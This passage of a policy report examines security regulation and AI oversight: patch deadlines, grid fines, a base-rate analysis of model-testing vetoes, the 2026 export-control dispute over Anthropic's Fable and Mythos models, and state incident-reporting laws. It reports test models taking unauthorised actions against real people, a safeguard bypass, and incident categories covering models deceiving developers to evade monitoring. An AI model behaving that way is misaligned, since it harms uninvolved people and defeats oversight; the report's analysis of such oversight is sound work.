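Most listed flaws are still not fixed on time. Edwards found that organisations met the deadline for 40 per cent of them. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the number of listed flaws facing a typical organisation also rose sharply. Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still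 falling behind.

Each repair added to an urgent list therefore takes staff time away from other repairs. CISA partly acknowledged this in its June 2026 directive, which lets agencies postpone less risky repairs. According to CyberScoop, CISA's analysis of one large agency found that 1 per cent of flaws fell under the new three-day deadline and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

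Differences between industries are weaker evidence that compulsion works. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports that health care and telecommunications companies fix critical flaws faster than others, and assumes that regulation is the reason. Edwards found that insurers and credit unions, which regulators also watch closely, were quick too. But technology companies, most of which face much lighter rules, were among the fastest in his data.

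### Whether publication hurries vendors

CERT/CC's threat to publish after 45 days works only if vendors respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC's analysis and its contacts at the vendors helped. But CERT/CC turns down minor flaws, so its cases may have been the ones that vendors cared about.

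The main result has a similar problem, because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and his colleagues had released. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch the flaws that finders had made public. The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

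To allow for this, the blogger fitted a Cox model, which estimates how severity, vendor size and other factors change the chance that an unpatched flaw is patched on a given day. He concluded that patches took about 35 per cent longer when finders reported privately, but he seems to have misread the result. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner. The coefficient for severe flaws, which vendors do fix faster, is positive, and so is the average effect of private reporting that the blog calculates. The reanalysis therefore appears to show that private reports led to quicker patches even after the adjustment, although the effect reverses for 2003. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times.

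Arora and colleagues' estimate may be right, but it depends heavily on how one allows for finders' choices. It is also two decades old, and it measures when vendors release patches, not when users install them. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* finds that the delay between reserving a flaw's number and publishing the flaw had shrunk to about 33 days by 2024, while the median time to fix a critical flaw was 1,668 days, more than four and a half years. Publishing early does little for a hospital that never installs the patch, and it helps attackers find the flaw.

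### Trees, power lines and fines

Since June 2007 NERC has been able to fine utilities if trees grow into major lines, as they did in Ohio before the blackout of 2003. Outages that trees cause by growing into lines are therefore a fair test of what the fines achieved. NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report Third Quarter 2009* (2009) counts them for lines of 230 kilovolts and above:

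| Year | Outages from trees growing into lines |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 |
| 2005 | 15 |
| 2006 | 9 |
| 2007 (fines from June) | 15 |
| 2008 | 11 |
| 2009 (January to September) | 3 |

The number fell from 15 to 11 in 2008, the first full year of fines, but that was still more than in 2006. It fell much further in 2009, when utilities reported none for July to September, usually the worst months, compared with five in the same months of 2008. This may be because companies cut more trees after seeing others fined. But outages from trees that fell from outside the utility's strip of land, which NERC does not fine, also dropped between those two summers, from six to three. Calmer weather may have helped, and with numbers this small, the drop could also be chance.

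Compulsory reporting also changes how many incidents are recorded. Department of Energy staff saw a large rise in the grid disturbances reported to them in 2007, when NERC's rules became mandatory. If utilities had left some tree outages unreported before then, the true improvement was larger than the table shows.

Broader measures of reliability are no more conclusive. NERC's *State of Reliability* found significantly fewer unplanned transmission outages that cut off customers in 2014, but warned of a growing risk from protective equipment that fails to operate when needed or operates when it should not. NERC was assessing the results of its own standards. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, by a consultant who advises utilities, calls the improvement since 2003 notable, but 2003 had a record blackout, so any other year would look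 good by comparison. Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented several large power companies, argues that mandatory standards have had little measurable effect because they can prevent relatively few outages.

The standards exist largely to prevent blackouts on the scale of 2003, which are too rare to show whether mandatory standards work better than voluntary ones. Nearly 38 years passed between the north-eastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003, and for most of that time utilities followed NERC's rules voluntarily. Two decades without another such blackout would not have been surprising under voluntary rules either.

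The costs are easier to find than the benefits. By the end of 2016, companies had incurred about $47.8 million in penalties under NERC's enforcement programme. Power Magazine's consultant estimates that compliance costs a small company $40,000 to $50,000 and a large transmission company hundreds of thousands of dollars. These sums are modest for an industry this size, and preventing one blackout like that of 2003 would repay them many times over. NERC may also put new competitors at a disadvantage, though this is less visible. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that NERC's structure favours established companies and that its outdated standards help to protect fossil-fuel plants as cleaner sources try to enter the market.

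Utilities have not solved the original problem. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's rules, reports in *Enforcement Explained* that violations of the tree standard since 2020 have carried a higher average penalty than those of any other standard outside cybersecurity.

### Deals, assessments and queues

In 2025, investors abandoned seven deals over CFIUS's objections or terms, about 3 percent of notices. That figure leaves out investors who expected trouble and never made an offer, who may be more numerous.

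Comparing investment before and after the 2018 act does not reveal how many deals the act deterred, because other events also affected investment. Chinese direct investment in the United States peaked in 2016 and had already collapsed by the time President Trump signed the act, largely because Beijing had begun to restrict money leaving the country. Tariffs, export controls and the pandemic followed. A better study would compare small stakes in critical technology, which the act brought under review, with small stakes in ordinary businesses, which it did not. Investors who moved their money from one group to the other would still distort the result. The benefits are just as hard to measure, because the government classifies much of what it knows about the technology that a blocked deal would have exposed.

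In the 2024 rule for CMMC, its security programme for contractors, the Pentagon estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small firm roughly $100,000 every three years, on top of the cost of meeting NIST's 110 requirements. There was also a long queue for certification. In August 2026, three months before the planned deadline, fewer than a quarter of the medium and large firms that the Pentagon expected to need a certificate could have had one, even if every certificate holder had been medium or large.

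Some of the queue came from firms that were waiting to see whether the Pentagon would enforce the requirement. Those firms saved money when it suspended the requirement in July, while firms that had prepared early had paid for certificates they did not yet need. It is unknown whether certification prevents theft of defence information, because too few firms have held certificates for long enough, and those that sought them first were probably already the best protected.

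### What companies and researchers stop telling

China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws could do harm in two ways. Spies might use the reports to attack foreign systems, and Chinese researchers might stop reporting flaws to foreign vendors. The Atlantic Council found that the reports reached the Ministry of State Security, so the ministry had the opportunity to use them in attacks, but the finding doesn't show how often it did. Microsoft argued in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but these hackers had been improving for years, and defenders were also catching more such attacks by other countries.

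It is even harder to detect whether researchers have stopped reporting flaws. One could count how often foreign vendors thank Chinese researchers by name in security notices, but a fall in that number might mean either fewer reports or that researchers who saw what happened to Alibaba Cloud had started to report anonymously.

American evidence on whether enforcement powers discourage information sharing consists mostly of interviews, such as CSC 2.0's about the E-ISAC. Nobody has published how often utilities followed their lawyers' advice to withhold information. Even if the E-ISAC released the total number of reports, that would not settle the question, because compulsory reports can increase while candid ones become rarer. The most useful figure would be the number of voluntary reports per member before and after reporting became compulsory in 2021, and the E-ISAC is well placed to calculate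 it.

### A test can be good enough for advice and too weak for a veto

A body that tests products makes mistakes, and the harm those mistakes do depends on what happens to a product that fails. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for AI models.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, to a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. On average, the test flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones, so about 84 per cent of the 11.6 flags are wrong.

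The test is useful as advice. A flagged model has a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 2 per cent before the test, so the developer knows which models to check more closely. If the flag is wrong, the developer loses some time on extra checks. But if a flag blocks release, the test keeps more than five safe models off the market for every dangerous one it stops.

More generally, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *c* the share of safe models that it clears. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is then

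ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Blocking can be right even when most blocks are mistaken, depending on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. In the example, blocking the flagged models prevents 1.8 dangerous releases but causes 9.8 mistaken blocks, so it is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than about 5.4 mistaken blocks (9.8 / 1.8). The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

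| Change to the example | Models flagged per 100 | Mistaken flags | Blocking is right if a missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 84% | 5.4 mistaken blocks |
| 10 models in 100 are dangerous | 18 | 50% | 1 mistaken block |
| 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous | 10.1 | 99% | 111 mistaken blocks |
| The test catches 99% of dangerous models | 11.8 | 83% | 4.9 mistaken blocks |
| The test clears 99% of safe models | 2.8 | 35% | 0.5 mistaken blocks |

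Because so few models are dangerous, catching more of them barely helps, while clearing more of the safe ones helps a great deal. Making a test more sensitive suits an adviser, but a body that has spent years on that may find it has improved the wrong thing once its findings can stop a release.

The test's misses matter too. Count each mistaken block as a cost of 1 and compare three policies:

| Cost of a missed danger | Release every model | Block flagged models | Block every model |
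|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10.4 | 98 |
| 100 | 200 | 29.8 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 209.8 | 98 |

If a missed danger is only 3 times as bad as a mistaken block, the best policy is to release everything and treat the flags as advice. At 100 times, the veto is clearly right, although 84 per cent of blocks are still mistaken. At 1,000 times, even the models that passed are too risky to release, because the test lets 0.2 dangerous ones through. Blocking everything becomes the best policy once a missed danger is more than 441 times as bad as a mistaken block. Anyone who believes that a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe should therefore want a much better test before trusting a clearance.

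Evaluators could improve the test by treating the first flag as advice and blocking only models that fail a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, mistaken blocks fall from 9.8 to about 1, while the number of dangerous models released rises from 0.2 to 0.38. This is worthwhile unless releasing one dangerous model does more harm than 49 mistaken blocks. But tests that use similar methods will often make the same mistakes, and then the second test helps much less.

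The harm from a missed danger also depends on what other models are available. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, blocking this one prevents less harm, so the case for a veto is weaker. The case is stronger if the veto only delays release, because a delay has much smaller downsides than a permanent ban.

Officials may not weigh these harms as society would. An official who guards their reputation, as Carpenter's drug regulator does, might consider one missed danger as bad as 100 mistaken blocks, while the public, if it could see both harms, would consider it as bad as 3. The official would then block the flagged models and the public would release them, even though both accept the same test results.

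## AI evaluation institutions and the release of models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, cannot forbid developers from releasing models, so their findings are formally advisory. In June 2026, however, the US government in effect forced two models off the market three days after their release, although American and British testers had examined one of them beforehand. Whether the testers have become gatekeepers depends on what happens to developers that ignore them, which in late 2026 varies by institution.

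### Two institutes that test by invitation

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not decide government regulation. The institute's researchers try to make the models they receive do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network, and the developer decides what to do about the findings.

CAISI works in much the same way. It signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

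A tester without power over developers can still harm other people. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacking tasks, with internet access and with important safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive e-mails and inventing identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute disclosed the figures itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Its agreements are with developers, and the programmers who received the e-mails had not agreed to take part in a test.

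### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a separate test under different officials. In it, President Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. The Commerce Department, representing NIST and therefore CAISI, has only a consulting role.

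The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. Trump's order sets no deadline for the answer and provides no appeal. It also includes a standard clause that bars anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

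His disclaimer of licensing provides only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Another clause leaves departments' existing legal powers alone, including export control. Even if the disclaimer is sincere, it could therefore give a developer no protection from the Commerce Department.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump's order rules out an "FDA for AI" but lays the groundwork for one, because officials cannot set a mandatory limit until they can measure whether a model has exceeded it. It considers Biden's 2023 order a weaker foundation.

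### The dispute over the letter of 12 June

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Fable to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted the letter's wording.

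The administration feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to do so with Fable. Officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Politico reported that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). There is a reasonable case for acting fast, because Anthropic itself rates Mythos above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a hole in Fable's safeguards might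 have given attackers the same skill while a longer inquiry went on.

Anthropic obeyed the letter but disputed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. It argued that perfect safeguards do not yet exist, and that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would, if applied to every company, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. If so, blocking Fable prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used the others. The government might answer that a narrow weakness sometimes leads to a more serious one. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block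 unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute.

An outsider would need the government's evaluation to judge between them. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for it in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Finally, they asked why the department had apparently skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

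#### The letter's legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Kessler testified that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letters are therefore quick to issue, but they also bypass the officials most likely to object.

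Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the letter was lawful. The rule the department cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but Lutnick restricted nearly all foreign nationals everywhere. It is also unclear what Anthropic exports, since someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it decided that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

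The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can laboriously work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the program as an export of that code. Another company, Legion Legaltech, made a similar argument in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June, while Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

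### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

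Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments. The company promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported weakness in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. These interruptions affect its customers, who had no part in the negotiation.

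The arrangement resembles a mitigation agreement with CFIUS, except that a company cleared by CFIUS gets a safe harbor and Anthropic did not. Earlier testing had not protected it either. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it does not say when they reached that verdict on the old ones. If they did so before 12 June, the department restricted the model against the view of its own testers. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI.

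In announcing the outcome, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Formally, he had ended a licence requirement, but he described this as an approval, the sort of decision that Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence of gatekeeping power because the company never received such a letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light".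 OpenAI had delayed that launch by about two weeks without any public legal order, after seeing what happened to a competitor. Rhode Island's book wholesaler was in a similar position when he stopped selling paperbacks that he had a right to sell.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still not public.

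Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". During the review, the government keeps the model in a secure environment, logs everyone who uses it, and limits the developer's own employees. Officials from several offices conduct the review, so no single office is accountable for it.

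Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, not the framework. Publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object would not help anyone cheat on the test.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Some smaller companies that make them told Nolan they fear this will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The framework also does not cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Three leading laboratories saw the rules in draft, while many smaller ones have not seen them. Carpenter's model of drug approval suggests that established firms would do better under review even if the reviewers were neutral, and in this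 case they also helped to shape the review.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, and Representative Lori Trahan, who wants binding rules, both objected to the arrangement's secrecy. Thierer called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Trahan said oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question.

### American testers first

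Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on 22 September. Days later, Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained the request by saying that the developers are American and that Washington has applied the same policy to "every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

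The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give the British early access without displeasing the US government.

The episode shows how little power UK AISI has over these companies. By Kelly's count, Anthropic twice in a month did not submit a model to the institute, which had no penalty to impose. A foreign government's request to two companies was nearly enough to end its early access to models. If American policy really had been to see every new frontier model first, the review was already more than a voluntary offer to developers.

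### Licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now in effect licenses AI models. It sets the standards models must meet, and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he objects that a president now holds this power in secret and without a statute, and could use it to favour friends. For example, a president could make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it limits sharing with foreign governments.

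The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June from a different starting point. It argues that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval, apparently not even the officials who grant it.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it is voluntary, as its name suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that the government invites developers and does not compel them. A review lasts up to 30 days, compared with 90 or more for a full CFIUS case, and the interventions of June delayed Anthropic by 18 days and OpenAI by about two weeks. Those delays matter to companies racing each other, but they are shorter than the ones most drug makers face. The Congressional Research Service worried in July that the scheme might be too weak, because major developers could decline to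 take part or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

A writer in Just Security argued that Trump could not have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop one. But if a company delays a launch because officials asked, there is no rule for a court to strike down, and the company that could complain usually wants the officials' goodwill for its next model. Bove notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

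Kessler came closest to settling the question when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. The framework is advisory, but Kessler was telling developers that they would reject it at their own peril, much like the Supreme Court's finding about agencies that reject the Fish and Wildlife Service's advisory opinion on the Klamath reservoirs.

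For the few American companies that make the most capable closed models, then, the review has become a de facto approval. Other developers can still skip it, as a buyer of hotels can skip a CFIUS review. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from two companies in one month, before the framework existed. If a developer refused a review and released its model without trouble, that would be strong evidence against this interpretation.

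It also looks like mission creep, though of the government's role, not CAISI's. Conner observes that no single step created a licensing regime. The Commerce Department sent the letter, the White House's cyber office made the request about the British, and a third group of officials wrote the framework. Congress voted on none of it. The steps would be deliberate expansion if the White House had planned them as one policy from the start, but an administration planning to license models would have had little reason to sign a disclaimer of licensing ten days before the letter.

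### A promise with no enforcer

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump. Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, appears to have published the same text as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the commitment as a sign that the government will stay with self-regulation.

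Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the commitment but says it leaves questions open. A "morally binding" promise gives nobody the power to withhold anything. But defence contractors also began by assessing themselves against a list of recommendations, and the Pentagon later planned to make outside certification a condition of some contracts. If an insurer or a government buyer asked for the audit reports, the auditors would gain a power over developers that the signatories did not explicitly discuss.

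### The EU AI Office's written powers

The European Union, by contrast, wrote the powers into law first. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which developers can check against their own records. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

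In the EU, a developer does not need permission to release a model. The AI Office can ask for documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

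The duties have applied since August 2025, but under the act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them with these penalties until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also approved a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show compliance in some other way, so the code works much like a presumption of conformity.

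The AI Office therefore has more formal power than CAISI or UK AISI, and the limits on that power are easier to find. But although it can veto a model, models do not need its approval to go on sale, so they stay on sale if the office is short of staff.

| Institution | Formal role | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Degree of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests models that developers offer | Nothing from the institute | Advice |
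| CAISI | Tests models under agreements and informs the Commerce Department | Worse relations with a department that controls exports | Expectation |
| NSA and the officials who run the framework | Decide which models are covered and review them | An export control letter | De facto approval, for a few closed American models |
| Commerce Department's export bureau | Can require a licence by letter | Breaking the law | Approval, once it has sent a letter |
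| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test models and have them restricted | Fines and withdrawal from the EU market | Presumption through the code, and a veto |

### Limits tied to a score

Developers could also create their own gate by agreeing to limit how capable their models may become. The limits might rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

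Such limits need a score, and one candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* words, and the model gives each word that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with the model and an agreed text can calculate it, which outsiders cannot do with the NSA's threshold.

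But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on it could push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks and can make it much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit would also give laboratories, which normally want the best score, a reason to prefer a slightly worse one.

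Even a perfect score would settle only when a laboratory must stop and show its safeguards. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and could hold up a release. If the laboratories judged each other, competitors would be deciding when a rival could go ahead, as the steel companies did when they packed the vote on plastic conduit. If the laboratories gave the job to CAISI, it could approve models, a power that neither its agreements nor Trump's order gave it.

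## AI disclosure institutions and control over information

Officials who receive reports about AI incidents help decide which events count as incidents, who else hears about them and how soon, though they cannot approve or ban a model. In Washington, officials have also begun to help choose which companies get early access to a powerful new model.

### Who receives the reports

California was the first state to require such reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires independent yearly audits of large developers, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to GW Regulatory Studies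 Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). All three laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident". In the engrossed text of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, the Illinois General Assembly used the same four categories as California:

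- Somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example through an unsupervised cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

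| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
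| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

Reports under New York's RAISE Act go to the Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo ran when she urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA. The department has experience licensing companies and can write further rules under the act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

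Large developers will also have to register in New York and Illinois. From January 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The engrossed bill does not let the agency reject a complete statement, so the requirement is not a licence. But the agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed and divide its estimate of the law's running costs among them. If legislators later wanted to add conditions, the list and the fee income would already be in place.

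Another provision could make federal guidance enforceable under state law. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow that document instead, but violates California law if it fails to comply. If CAISI published voluntary guidance on incident reports, California could make it binding on every developer that opted in, much as the Pentagon made NIST's security guide binding through contracts.

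California also collects information about dangers that have not yet caused harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office's portal also accepts incident reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

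EU rules cover a wider range of harm. Makers of the largest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other harm.

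The Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse handles software flaws, not incidents, and prioritizes repairs and patch distribution. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that Trump left the clearinghouse's governance and participants' liability protection undefined. He also did not say whether the public could request companies' submissions or whether regulators could use them against the companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect some submissions, if Congress keeps renewing it.

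Congress may change who receives the state reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft that would create federal incident reporting and restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

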